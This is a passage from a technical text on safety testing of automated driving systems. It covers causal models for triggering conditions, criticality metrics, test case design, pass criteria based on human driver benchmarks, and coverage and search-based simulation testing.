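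The calculation also assumes that miss rates are the same for an image brightened by software as for an object that was bright to begin with. A real team would have to test this assumption. Software cannot restore detail that the camera never captured, so the rates may well differ.

If the team leaves the camera alone and the weather is similar, the observed figure of 4.8% is still the correct prediction for the share of bright objects the camera will miss next year. Estimating residual risk for an existing car requires observed probabilities like this one, while do-probabilities are for deciding what to change.

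### Choosing what to adjust for

Reweighting by the weather is an example of back-door adjustment. The general formula is:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) × P(S = s)

S is the set of variables to adjust for, and the sum runs over all their values s. In the camera example, X is luminance, Y is whether the camera misses the object, and S is the weather. The ordinary probability P(Y = y | X = x) has the same form but uses the weights P(S = s | X = x), which describe the weather only when it is bright.

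The formula gives the right answer only if S contains nothing that X influences and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such a "back-door" path usually runs through a common cause, such as weather, which affects both luminance and detection. Software can search a graph for suitable sets.

Adjusting for more variables can make a causal analysis less reliable. Suppose a car saves a recording only when it brakes hard, and it brakes hard only if a pedestrian steps out suddenly or the camera detects somebody late. In any saved recording without a sudden pedestrian, the camera must have detected somebody late. The two causes will therefore be correlated in the saved recordings, even if they are unrelated on the road. A common effect such as hard braking is called a collider, and adjusting for it or selecting data by it can create a correlation between causes that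 are otherwise unrelated.

One variable can be a confounder and a collider at once. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, gives a graph in which one background variable influences both X and Y but is also a common effect of two others. Adjusting for it alone gives the wrong estimate of X's effect on Y, and also adjusting for either of the other two corrects this.

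A randomised experiment avoids the problem because X is assigned at random, so no common cause can influence it. Koopmann and colleagues explain that engineers can seldom run one in traffic, because nobody may create black ice on a public road as an experiment and the other road users could hardly give informed consent. Experiments on a proving ground are possible, but their results apply to public roads only if the causes work the same way in both places. Each experiment also answers only one causal question, whereas one set of road data can be used to answer many if the causal graph is correct.

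### Criticality analysis

Engineers still have to decide which conditions to model causally. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, describes the method used in the VVM project. Criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved in a traffic situation if it continues. A criticality phenomenon is a factor associated with higher criticality, such as heavy rain or a parked van that hides a pedestrian. Engineers use the method to look for dangers that a whole class of vehicles will face, rather than to analyze the hazards of one vehicle.

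Koopmann and colleagues added Pearl's theory to this method. They turn each phenomenon into a variable with two values, present and absent, but it is hard to choose the threshold between them. The definitions of heavy rain they quote include an American one that starts at 7.6 mm in an hour and the German weather service's, which starts at 10 mm. A shower that brings 8 mm in an hour would therefore count as heavy rain in one data set but not in another. If the threshold is very low, the effect of heavy rain could disappear from the data.

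The analysts also choose a criticality metric, such as braking distance, to measure how dangerous the situation is. They then draw a graph of what causes the phenomenon and how the phenomenon affects the metric. The graph applies within a stated context, such as a junction with no other relevant vehicles. Koopmann and colleagues call the graph and its context together a causal relation. A narrow context makes the graph simpler, but the result covers fewer situations.

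They use the causal relation to answer four questions:

1. Do the causes in the graph explain when the phenomenon occurs?
2. How much does the phenomenon raise criticality?
3. How much of the measured criticality does the phenomenon account for?
4. How much would a proposed safety principle reduce criticality?

Two measures address the second question. The average causal effect (ACE) is the difference E(φ | do(present)) − E(φ | do(absent)), where φ is the metric and E is its expected value. The relative causal effect (RCE) is the ratio E(φ | do(present)) / E(φ | do(absent)), so an RCE of 1 means no effect.

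In an invented example about heavy rain, φ is 1 if the braking distance is long and 0 if it is short. The ACE is 0.2 and the RCE is 1.5, so heavy rain raises the chance of a long braking distance from 40% to 60%. For the third question, Koopmann and colleagues calculate the fraction by which average criticality would fall if the phenomenon never occurred, which is only 14% in this example. A phenomenon that has a strong effect when it occurs can still account for a small part of total criticality if it is rare.

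In the same example, Koopmann and colleagues compare an invented "reality" with an expert's model that has the wrong causes for heavy rain. The model predicts exactly the right frequency of heavy rain, so the error appears only when they compare how rain depends on other variables. They add that even matching dependencies would not prove the causes right, because different causal graphs can fit the same observations.

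To derive a safety principle from a phenomenon, analysts first confirm that they can observe the phenomenon and that it correlates with higher criticality. If no existing causal relation explains the correlation, they draw one and revise it until it fits the data well enough. Then they estimate the phenomenon's effect on criticality. If the effect is small, the correlation was probably spurious, and they stop. Otherwise they look for influential variables that the manufacturer can control and write the safety principle as an intervention on them. If the principle is too weak, they try other variables.

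### The low-friction example

The main example in the 2022 paper is reduced friction between tyre and road, defined as a coefficient of 0.4 or less. Koopmann and colleagues measure its effect with two ratios. The Brake Threat Number is the deceleration the driving task requires divided by the deceleration available. The Steer Threat Number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. If either ratio is above 1, the car cannot do what the task requires.

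On a level road, a car's maximum deceleration is roughly the coefficient of friction times 9.8 m/s². If a car needs to brake at 3 m/s² for a junction, its Brake Threat Number is about 0.38 at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 0.76 at 0.4. The car can stop in both cases, but it has much less braking capacity to spare at the lower friction.

The graph contains about 40 variables, from the date and the dew point to leaves on the road and the mass of the car. Its context is a curved road or a junction without roadworks, where no other vehicle affects what the car does. Measuring all 40 on every drive would be a large task. Koopmann and colleagues therefore had software search the graph for an adjustment set, and it returned nine variables:

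| Source of the data | Variables to record |
|---|---|
| Sensors in the vehicle | Tyre temperature, tyre pressure |
| The car's planner | Planned steering, planned acceleration |
| Electronic stability control | Wheel slip along the direction of travel, slip angle |
| Markings on the tyre | Tyre type, wet-grip rating |
| Satellite positioning | Forward speed |

The team must also record friction and the criticality metric. Weather and season are missing from the table because the nine variables already block the back-door paths through them. Drawing the graph before collecting data helps the team avoid recording the weather in detail while omitting the tyre data this question requires.

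One safety principle that Koopmann and colleagues derive is that the ADS must not operate in freezing temperatures when precipitation reaches 10 mm an hour. They contrast it with a general rule, such as always keeping 5 metres from other road users. The general rule would lower the average threat numbers too, but it would not help a car on an icy bend with no other road users nearby, and it would keep the car needlessly far from parked vehicles.

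However, treating the freezing-rain rule as an intervention is questionable, because the ADS cannot change the road temperature. Excluding freezing rain from the ODD selects the days on which the car drives, and those days may differ in other ways, such as in the tyres cars use. To predict criticality within the smaller ODD, an analyst should therefore use observed probabilities from the remaining days. The do-probability suits measures that change the car or how it drives, such as better tyres or a lower speed.

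The 2022 paper gave no numbers for the low-friction graph. Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2025) published a revised version under the same title, whose main example is the effect of low friction on the Brake Threat Number alone.

### Two sensors: a fault tree against a causal network

Gansch and colleagues compare a causal network with a fault tree for a car that has two sensors. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distant objects. Software combines their outputs, so the car normally misses an object only if both sensors do. The probabilities are again invented, though Gansch and colleagues consider them close to those in a realistic application.

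The fault tree treats the four conditions as independent. The network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, because other vehicles hide objects and small objects are easier to hide. Dense traffic therefore affects sensor 2 directly and sensor 1 through occlusion.

Engineers who use fault trees often rank causes by "risk reduction worth", which is how many times rarer the failure would become if the cause never occurred. In the fault tree, this number is infinite for both dense traffic and distant objects, because the tree allows an object to be missed only when both are present. In the network, it is 3.59 for dense traffic and 2.31 for distant objects. The comparison is not quite fair to fault trees, because a fault tree with a branch for "other causes" would have avoided the infinite values too. Gansch and colleagues also allowed for small errors in how failures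 combine in the network.

Analysts can instead use a causal network to rank conditions by relative causal effect. Here, that effect is the probability of a missed object when the condition is set deliberately, divided by the probability under a harmless reference condition.

| Condition | Reference | Relative causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Light traffic | 9.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 |
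| Largely hidden object | Fully visible object | 3.95 |
| Small object | Object of normal size | 2.66 |

The probability tables behind these ratios imply that the car misses about 3.9 objects in 10,000 in dense traffic and 0.4 in 10,000 in light traffic.

The ranking depends partly on how analysts divide each variable. The table uses three levels of occlusion. If analysts use only two levels for each condition, such as "largely hidden" and everything else, the effect of occlusion falls to 2.41 and that of small objects rises to 3.50, so the two change places even though the sensors are the same.

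The relative causal effect also does not account for how often a condition occurs. Gansch and colleagues therefore propose a causal form of risk reduction worth, which divides the overall miss rate by the miss rate with the condition fixed at its reference value. For occlusion, this ratio is 1.97. The correlational version is 2.49, which overstates the benefit of keeping objects visible because fully visible objects also tend to be large and to appear in light traffic.

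The pair of conditions with the largest joint effect is heavy occlusion and dense traffic. A miss is 32.1 times as likely for a largely hidden object in dense traffic as for a fully visible object in light traffic. This is almost exactly the product of the separate effects, which are 3.95 for hiding the object in light traffic and 8.13 for dense traffic around a visible object. The effects multiply because each condition weakens a different sensor, and the car usually loses the object only if both sensors fail. The next largest joint effect is 26.4, for a small object in dense traffic. Small size and heavy occlusion both affect sensor 1, and their joint effect is only 9.7.

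Finally, Gansch and colleagues divide the harmful effect of dense traffic by causal path. They calculate what would happen if traffic were dense along one path of the graph and light along the other, a combination that cannot occur on a real street. The direct path through sensor 2 accounts for 82% of the effect, and the path through occlusion for only 2%. The remaining 16% or so arises only if both sensors get worse at the same time.

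### From rankings to test scenarios

A test team could start with the top-ranked pair, which as a functional scenario would be a largely hidden pedestrian on a busy street. The team would then set ranges for the number of vehicles and the visible share of the pedestrian, and vary one while holding the other fixed. The path analysis also shows, as the ranking alone does not, that dense traffic mostly acts through sensor 2, so the team also needs scenes with many vehicles and a pedestrian in plain view. A track test with a single parked van would largely miss this effect.

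Neurohr applied the approach to a crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car with a front camera and a standard object detector approaches a cyclist who ignores the car's right of way, while up to seven parked cars may block the view. Neurohr ran 900 combinations of positions, speeds and weather, and measured the deceleration the car needed to avoid a collision.

Parked cars that hid the cyclist raised the required deceleration by 2.01 m/s², from about 2.5 to 4.5 m/s² (a factor of 1.82). Poor light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with good light (a factor of 1.28). On this evidence, a team with limited time should test occlusion before poor light.

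Heavy rain had practically no effect, with a relative effect of 0.99. Neurohr attributes this to CARLA not modeling the influence of rain in this situation. A reader unaware of this limitation might have removed rain from the test plan. A causal effect calculated from simulated data describes the simulator and may not hold on the road.

Researchers have also used causal models to test driver-assistance systems, which support a human driver. In *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS*, Maier, Grabinger and colleagues (2024) combine data from different sources into one causal model of such a system and use it for scenario-based testing. They argue that causal models suit this purpose because people can read them, computers can process them, and they can handle incomplete data.

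HolmeS3, a research project funded by the state of Bavaria from 2020 to 2023, built a test process on the same idea. The partners were a technical university, the engineering firm e:fs TechHub and the software-testing company imbus. According to imbus' *News from the innovation project HolmeS³*, the project's early work included causal models for cut-in scenarios, in which another car moves into the lane ahead. The team searched a causal model for "corner cases" (combinations of parameter values that could be dangerous), ranked them by risk and ran them in a simulator. One example from imbus is an emergency brake assistant in a car following another on a straight road, in varying weather and at varying speeds.

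According to imbus, which sells software for managing such tests, one corner case can stand in for several other combinations and so greatly reduce the number of tests. That is plausible, but it depends on the causal model being correct. If the model wrongly omits an arrow, testers will skip the tests that could have revealed the mistake.

### Checking the graph against recorded data

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch (2021) checked a network drawn by two experts against recordings from a car with four lidar sensors, driven mostly on European highways. The network listed reasons why the software might miss a vehicle: other objects hide it, it lies partly outside the field of view, or reflections disturb the sensor. Weather, road condition and lighting influenced the reflections. The team estimated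 the network's probabilities from 80% of the data and then searched the other 20% for scenes that were very unlikely according to the network.

The experts reviewed 62 scenes with missed objects. They found no explanation for 29, and in the other 33 they identified possible causes that the network lacked, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions. Some of the apparent misses may have been errors in the labels that people had added to the recordings.

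The team then added traffic density to the network and repeated the test. The number of unlikely scenes fell by about 25% for missed objects and by about 50% for occlusion, but rose by 8% for reflections. Adee and colleagues concluded that dense traffic causes both occlusion and missed objects, and did not link it to reflections. Their own experts had overlooked this confounder, which has the same place in the graph as in the invented two-sensor example. The team also tested whether a vehicle was parked or moving, but rejected this as a cause because it made the fit worse.

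A better fit does not prove causation, and Adee and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded third variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They also had 199,645 data points from highways but only 863 from cities, so they could not determine whether city driving, the setting that matters for the hidden pedestrian, makes a difference. In a doctoral thesis, Adee criticises treating a safety model as finished once experts have drawn it, and the lidar study gives good reason to revise such models as data come in.

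Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks*, relied more on data and less on experts. They used algorithms to search for a graph that fitted more than 300,000 crash records from the US state of Maryland, with some arrows required or forbidden in advance. They then used the resulting network and common combinations of conditions, such as rain, a slippery road and poor light, to generate 89 high-risk scenarios from five starting scenarios, and ran them in CARLA.

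To check the graph, Zhao and colleagues added a random common cause to the data, which changed one estimated effect only slightly, from 1,854 to 1,801. They also replaced a supposed cause with random values, and the effect largely disappeared. As they admit, such checks do not confirm that the graph is correct. A graph that omits an important variable could pass both.

The Maryland data contain only crashes. Many conditions can contribute to a crash, so selecting only crashes can create false correlations between those conditions, as with the recordings of hard braking. Without records of uneventful driving, the data also cannot show how much rain raises the chance of a crash. The network is useful for suggesting scenarios, but its probabilities should not be used to estimate risk.

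### Where causal models can mislead

The most basic objection to causal models is that their results depend on a graph that nobody can fully verify from data. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data, because people are better at explaining mechanisms than at guessing frequencies. This division is sensible, but experts can forget a cause as easily as they can in a fault tree. The graph does let critics see and dispute each assumption. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) instead learns the graph itself from data on the system under test, because the system's true causal graph is often unknown.

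Unmeasured confounders are a problem even if the graph is right. If Gansch and colleagues' camera data had not included the weather, no calculation could have recovered the 5.85% from luminance and detection alone. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for software testing in general, including tests of driving systems.

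Feedback is hard to model because the graphs cannot contain loops. Two drivers who meet at a junction react to each other continually, so each one's behaviour is both a cause and an effect. Koopmann and colleagues left such interactions out of the low-friction example and suggest models in which each node represents a process over time. Feedback also occurs within a single car. Their adjustment set includes wheel slip and is valid only if friction does not influence slip. But a wheel that brakes on ice starts to slip, and the slip changes the friction. Adjusting for slip could therefore hide part of the effect that the analysts want to measure.

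The method also needs a lot of data. Dividing each of the nine adjustment variables into just three levels would give 19,683 combinations. The formula needs an estimate of criticality with and without low friction for each combination that occurs, and many would be rare. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of drones that film traffic, which record very little in heavy rain or strong wind. Using fewer levels reduces the data needed, but it makes the estimates cruder and can change the ranking, as it did for occlusion.

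Even when an effect on a criticality metric is correct, engineers still need exposure, failure and severity figures to turn it into a crash risk, as they do for any estimate of residual risk. In Neurohr's simulation, parked cars raised the required deceleration by 2 m/s². On a dry road, the car may brake harder without anyone being hurt, but on ice the same increase could make a collision unavoidable. Neurohr leaves open which criticality metrics, if any, can stand in for the risk of harm.

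## Turning a scenario into a test with a pass criterion

A hazard analysis can identify a dangerous scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, but that description is not specific enough to run in a simulator or on a test track. The test team has to choose parameters and their ranges, write the scenario in a format the equipment can read, fix a value for each parameter and decide what counts as a pass. Each of these choices can change the result for the same car.

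### Choosing parameters and ranges

For the hidden pedestrian, the team might choose as parameters the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the pedestrian's walking speed and the grip of the road. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) observe in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that many studies choose such parameters without giving a reason. They examined how much the choice matters for UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane.

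The regulation uses three types of scenario: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. The researchers found examples of all three in drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. None of the recorded drivers came close to a collision, so the researchers also varied the gap to the car ahead, down to 0.2 seconds.

The researchers simulated each example twice, first with the recorded movements and then with a few parameters like those in the regulation. For a braking car, these were its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. With most of the simulated drivers and pass criteria, many runs that had failed with the recorded braking passed in the simplified version. Simplifying a cut-in could have the opposite effect. If the researchers treated the lane change as instantaneous, the following car had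 less time to react and failed runs that it had passed before. Such false failures take up engineers' time but are less serious than false passes, which can leave a dangerous weakness in the car.

Extra parameters often brought the results closer to the recordings, but each one makes it harder to estimate how often a combination of values occurs and to test the whole range. De Gelder and Op den Camp want the regulation to require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters.

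Motorway recordings provide little data on pedestrians behind vans, so a team testing city driving needs other data. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a dissertation written with Volkswagen, describes software that turns recordings from automated test cars in Hamburg into scenarios. The software takes the five seconds before and after the moment the automated driving was disengaged, and removes objects that were irrelevant to the car. In ten validation recordings, it reduced the number of objects per recording from 39–163 to 4–11, and kept every object that people had marked as relevant.

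However, the software cannot restore an object that the car's sensors missed completely. If neither the camera nor the lidar detected a pedestrian, the reconstructed scenario would not include that pedestrian.

### Writing the test case

Engineers need a common language to run a scenario on different simulators and test tracks. *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings) proposes two versions of each description: a text for regulators and system engineers, and a machine-readable file for the test equipment. Engineers can describe a scenario with two open formats, OpenDRIVE for the road and OpenSCENARIO for the road users' actions and the environment.

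The scenario description can trigger an action at a set time or in response to what another road user does. If the pedestrian steps out four seconds after the start, a car that drives a little slower than expected will still be far away, and the test becomes easy. If the pedestrian instead steps out when the car is 15 metres away, every car faces the same gap, and one that slowed down beside the van has more time to stop.

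The finished description becomes part of a test case. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), covers this step for systems at Level 3 and above. According to its scope, as published by BSI, a test case must include an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and expected results. For the hidden pedestrian, the inputs might be a speed of 40 km/h, a dry road and a gap of 15 metres, and the expected result might be that the car stops without touching the pedestrian.

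The platform can be a simulator, a test track or a public road. A simulator can run thousands of versions of a scenario, while a track test with a dummy uses real brakes and sensors but allows far fewer runs. On public roads, engineers can observe situations they did not plan, but they cannot send a pedestrian out in front of a car. The proposed UN global regulation requires evidence from all three, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

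ISO 34505 also has a clause on deciding which scenarios to test first. In the final draft, ISO suggests measuring how critical a scenario is likely to be with a weighted sum of the expected time to collision and the expected relative speed at impact. The definition gives no weights, so two teams could rank the same scenarios differently.

After a test, engineers have to compare what happened with what they specified, since a dummy may have started late or the car may have arrived too fast. Other clauses contain requirements concerning the validity of simulated tests, how often the scenario occurs in reality, and the traceability of results. The clause on coverage contains only recommendations.

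### The hidden pedestrian in numbers

Suppose the car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears. It then slows at a constant 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. For a speed *v*, a reaction time *t* and a deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) on a dry road, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop. It travels 5.6 metres before it brakes and 8.8 metres while braking. The table compares three tests in which the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead and stays in the car's path. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until impact if everyone keeps the same course and speed. The Brake Threat Number compares the braking the car needs with the braking available, and is calculated here for the moment the brakes start to act.

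| Test | Stopping distance | TTC when the pedestrian appears | Brake Threat Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h, dry | 14.4 m | 1.35 s | 0.93 | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 50 km/h, dry | 20.7 m | 1.08 s | 1.71 | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 40 km/h, wet | 21.0 m | 1.35 s | 1.63 | Hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h |

The two dry tests show only that the boundary between stopping in time and hitting the pedestrian lies between 40 and 50 km/h. Solving the formula for speed puts it at about 41 km/h on the dry road and 33 km/h on the wet one. Further tests are most informative near these speeds, because at 20 or 70 km/h the outcome is obvious. With many parameters and a real ADS, no simple formula gives the boundary, so engineers use automated search to find it.

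A criticality metric measures how close each run came to a collision. If the only criterion is no collision, stopping 60 centimetres short is as good as stopping 10 metres short. De Gelder and Op den Camp also tried two stricter criteria in their motorway study, requiring either that TTC stay above 1 second or that the Brake Threat Number stay below 0.8. In the pedestrian example, the 40 km/h run on the dry road fails both. The highest speed at which the car passes falls from 41 km/h to about 38 km/h with the Brake Threat Number and 35 km/h with TTC.

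TTC can also mislead because it does not account for grip. At 40 km/h, it is 1.35 seconds when the pedestrian appears, whether the road is wet or dry. The Brake Threat Number does account for grip, but engineers need to know the available grip to calculate it.

### What counts as a pass

"No collision" is the easiest criterion to check, and it doesn't require a model of a human driver. But it treats every collision as a failure of the ADS. If the pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of the car when it is travelling at 40 km/h, the car hits them before it starts to brake. Any moving car will hit a pedestrian who steps out close enough, so the team has to decide which collisions it can reasonably expect the car to avoid.

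UN Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and uses a simulated human driver as the benchmark for "preventable". The newer UN rules extend this comparison beyond motorway lane-keeping. The January 2026 draft sets a competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard for an ADS, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) reported the same standard for the regulation that followed in June.

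Engineers can compare a system with a simulated driver in each scenario, which they cannot do with an accident rate. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives this as a reason for using driver models, since it is hard to prove that a system has reached a target accident rate throughout its ODD. The difficulty with these models is deciding how a careful driver behaves.

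Regulation 157 includes two simulated drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) explains how each responds to a cut-in. The "competent and careful" driver starts to perceive a risk when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After another 1.15 seconds, this driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, checks for danger earlier and brakes in proportion to it.

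Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which the human driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. The cut-ins came from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The "competent and careful" model braked later than the human in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. In four others it did not respond at all. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, often much earlier, and may have overreacted to small sideways movements.

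The comparison somewhat favours the humans because the researchers chose events in which the human avoided the crash. They also left out distracted drivers and those who steered away. Even so, a benchmark that crashes where ordinary attentive drivers did not is a poor model of a careful driver.

The choice of model can matter a lot. De Gelder and Op den Camp compared these two drivers with two others, one that follows a TTC threshold in the text of Regulation 157 and one that uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances. The table gives the number of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

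| Simulated driver | Cut-ins (3,620 runs) | Braking car ahead (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| TTC threshold from the regulation's text | 349 | 2,202 |
| "Competent and careful" driver | 538 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 15 |

The researchers deliberately shortened many of the gaps, so these figures are not crash rates for the road. But if an ADS only has to avoid the collisions that its benchmark avoids, it could collide in 1,303 of the braking runs and still pass with the "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark, compared with only 15 with the Fuzzy Safety Model.

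The regulation does not apply its models to pedestrians. If someone did, an ADS could hit the pedestrian in this scenario and still pass, because the modelled driver would hit the pedestrian too. At 40 km/h, a driver who needs 1.15 seconds before braking travels 12.8 of the 15 metres and then hits the pedestrian at almost full speed. A careful person might have slowed down before reaching the van, but a model that responds only once the pedestrian appears leaves that out.

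Waymo's own reference driver, NIEON, represents a person who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Using it still requires assuming how fast the person was driving when the conflict began.

Engineers can also check whether the car obeys traffic rules, which can reveal bad driving in runs where nothing goes wrong, such as passing a cyclist too closely. In a worked example, Zhu expects the car to leave 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist and to approach a pedestrian crossing at moderate speed. The first requirement is easy to measure, but "moderate" needs a number before software can check it. Obeying the rules also doesn't always prevent harm. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the car in the second test could be driving legally when it hits the pedestrian.

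Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise virtual testing for concentrating on collision avoidance and propose judging driving behaviour as a whole. For the hidden pedestrian, a team could require the car to slow down beside the van as well as avoid the collision. The team could then reject a car that approached too fast, even if no driver could have stopped in time once the pedestrian appeared.

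### Generating tests from triggering conditions

A failed test is more useful if engineers can tell what caused the failure. If a car follows a cyclist too closely in the rain, the cause could be the rain, or the car may handle cyclists badly in any weather. Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025) therefore add possible triggering conditions to scenarios that the car has already passed without them (*Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*).

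In Zhu's dissertation, engineers combine a condition with a scenario only after checking that the scenario contains what the condition needs and that the other road users can keep their original movements. The case study started with a car following another vehicle along a straight two-lane city street in daylight. Roadworks in the lane did not fit because the vehicle ahead would have driven into them, and a hidden right-of-way sign did not fit because the street had no such sign. The third candidate, an oncoming car that pulls into the test car's lane to overtake a stationary vehicle, did fit.

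The team then worked out which values made sense. The vehicle ahead of the test car had to get past before the oncoming car pulled out. Getting past took 3.6 seconds with the chosen positions and speeds, which limited how fast the oncoming car could drive from any given starting point. Experts picked three pairs of values within this limit and ran them in the CARLA simulator with Apollo, an automated driving software package. A run passed if there was no collision.

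| Initial distance between the two cars | Speed of the oncoming car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 32 km/h | Apollo stops with 16.3 m to spare |
| 140 m | 40 km/h | Apollo stops with 5.6 m to spare |
| 160 m | 40 km/h | Collision |

The only difference between the last two tests is that the oncoming car starts 20 metres further away. This makes the situation worse because the oncoming car pulls out later, when the test car is closer. A tester who assumed that more distance is always safer would have missed the collision.

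In all three tests, Apollo was slow to predict that the oncoming car would change lanes. It reacted only once the car's predicted path crossed Apollo's driving area, and did not use the presence of the stationary vehicle to predict overtaking. The simulator gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings, so the tests revealed a weakness in prediction and planning without testing the sensors.

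The team also checked on paper whether 12 conditions were compatible with 16 scenarios, and 94 of the 192 pairs were. The rules can therefore produce many candidate tests, but this check did not show whether those tests would find failures. Zhu acknowledges that the rules may reflect the experts' biases and that checking pairs by hand would not work for a large catalogue. The rules can also exclude useful tests. For example, roadworks that force the car ahead to swerve could suddenly reveal an obstacle that the ADS has to avoid, but the rules exclude this test because a condition must leave other road users' movements unchanged.

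A condition stays in the catalogue even if the car passes every test of it. If the experts had run only the first of the three tests, Apollo would have passed comfortably.

### What a coverage figure means

Coverage is the share of the items on a list that the tests include. The list might contain road types, weather and times of day for the ODD, or ranges of values for a parameter such as speed. One run in rain and another at night cover both conditions separately, but not rain at night, so some teams also count combinations.

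*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports 100% coverage of five parameters, including the car's speed and the distance to the pedestrian or cyclist. Its index takes the share of values tested for each parameter separately, then averages the five shares. The parameters had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which make 15,120 combinations, so the 1,024 simulations covered at most 7% of them. Nine well-chosen simulations would also have scored 100%, because no parameter had more than nine values.

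The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. If the hidden pedestrian scenario has four conditions (light, clothing, road surface and speed) with three values each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Ten such conditions would give 59,049.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one run. Nine runs are enough for the four conditions, but they include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. For example, low sun and dark clothing occur together in only one run, at one speed. If that speed is 30 km/h, the car may detect the pedestrian late and still stop. The test plan would then miss a collision that happens only with low sun and dark clothing at 50 km/h.

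Broad test suites cover many known cases but may miss the rare dangerous ones. A team can instead concentrate on the cases it expects to be dangerous, but Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues point out in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that such suites tend to be less diverse.

For triggering conditions, Zhu suggests dividing the number of test cases run by the number that the known conditions could produce. A hypothetical team has 5,000 ordinary scenarios and 100 triggering conditions, each of which fits 50 scenarios. The 5,000 ordinary scenarios and 5,000 combinations with a triggering condition make 10,000 test cases described in words, so even a million runs would allow an average of only 100 sets of values for each.

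None of these figures is the probability that the car is safe. A test counts towards coverage whether the car passes or fails. In Chandra Shekar and Arab's simulations, the car crashed in 127 of the 1,024 runs despite the perfect coverage score. Passing every test would not prove the car safe either, because each run represents a whole band of values. If a team divides speed into bands of 5 km/h, a run at 40 km/h on a dry road covers the band from 40 to 45, although the car would hit the pedestrian at 42.

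Coverage also usually gives every item on the list the same weight, however often it occurs, so a plan that includes 99% of the combinations may leave out one that the car meets every evening. Conditions missing from the list do not lower the coverage figure.

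## Simulation experiments: searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Engineers run scenarios in a simulator to find failures to fix and to estimate how often the ADS would fail in ordinary traffic. When searching for failures, they pick the tests most likely to cause one. Because these situations are rarer on the road than in the tests, engineers who use the results to estimate a failure rate must know how much rarer they are and correct for the difference.

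In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested the Apollo driving software in rear-end scenarios, choosing the test values either with a search program or at random. Apollo crashed in 23.0% of the tests chosen by the search and 4.4% of the random ones. Even the 4.4% is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road, because Zhou took the parameter ranges from real crashes and did not account for how common each combination is in normal driving.

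### Searching for failures

In search-based testing, a program uses the result of each test to choose the next one. In the hidden-pedestrian scenario, it might start with a car at 40 km/h and a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead. It runs the test and records a criticality metric, such as the lowest time to collision. Then it changes one of these values slightly, runs the test again, and usually keeps the change if the car came closer to hitting the pedestrian.

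Zhou began with 143 crashes between two passenger cars in China and built a scenario from the most common type, the rear-end crash. The scenario has four parameters: the speeds of both cars, the distance between them, and how hard the car in front brakes. Dividing each parameter's range into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios, and each method could run up to 11,000 tests. The search sometimes accepted a less dangerous scenario than the last one so it could leave one cluster of crashes and look for others.

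Zhou reports that the search covered 96.8% of crash scenarios. Zhou defines 100% as every crash that at least one of the four compared methods found, so a crash that all four missed would not count. The 96.8% is hard to interpret because the other coverage figures do not fit this definition. For harmless scenarios, the four methods' figures add up to only 56%, when they should add up to at least 100%.

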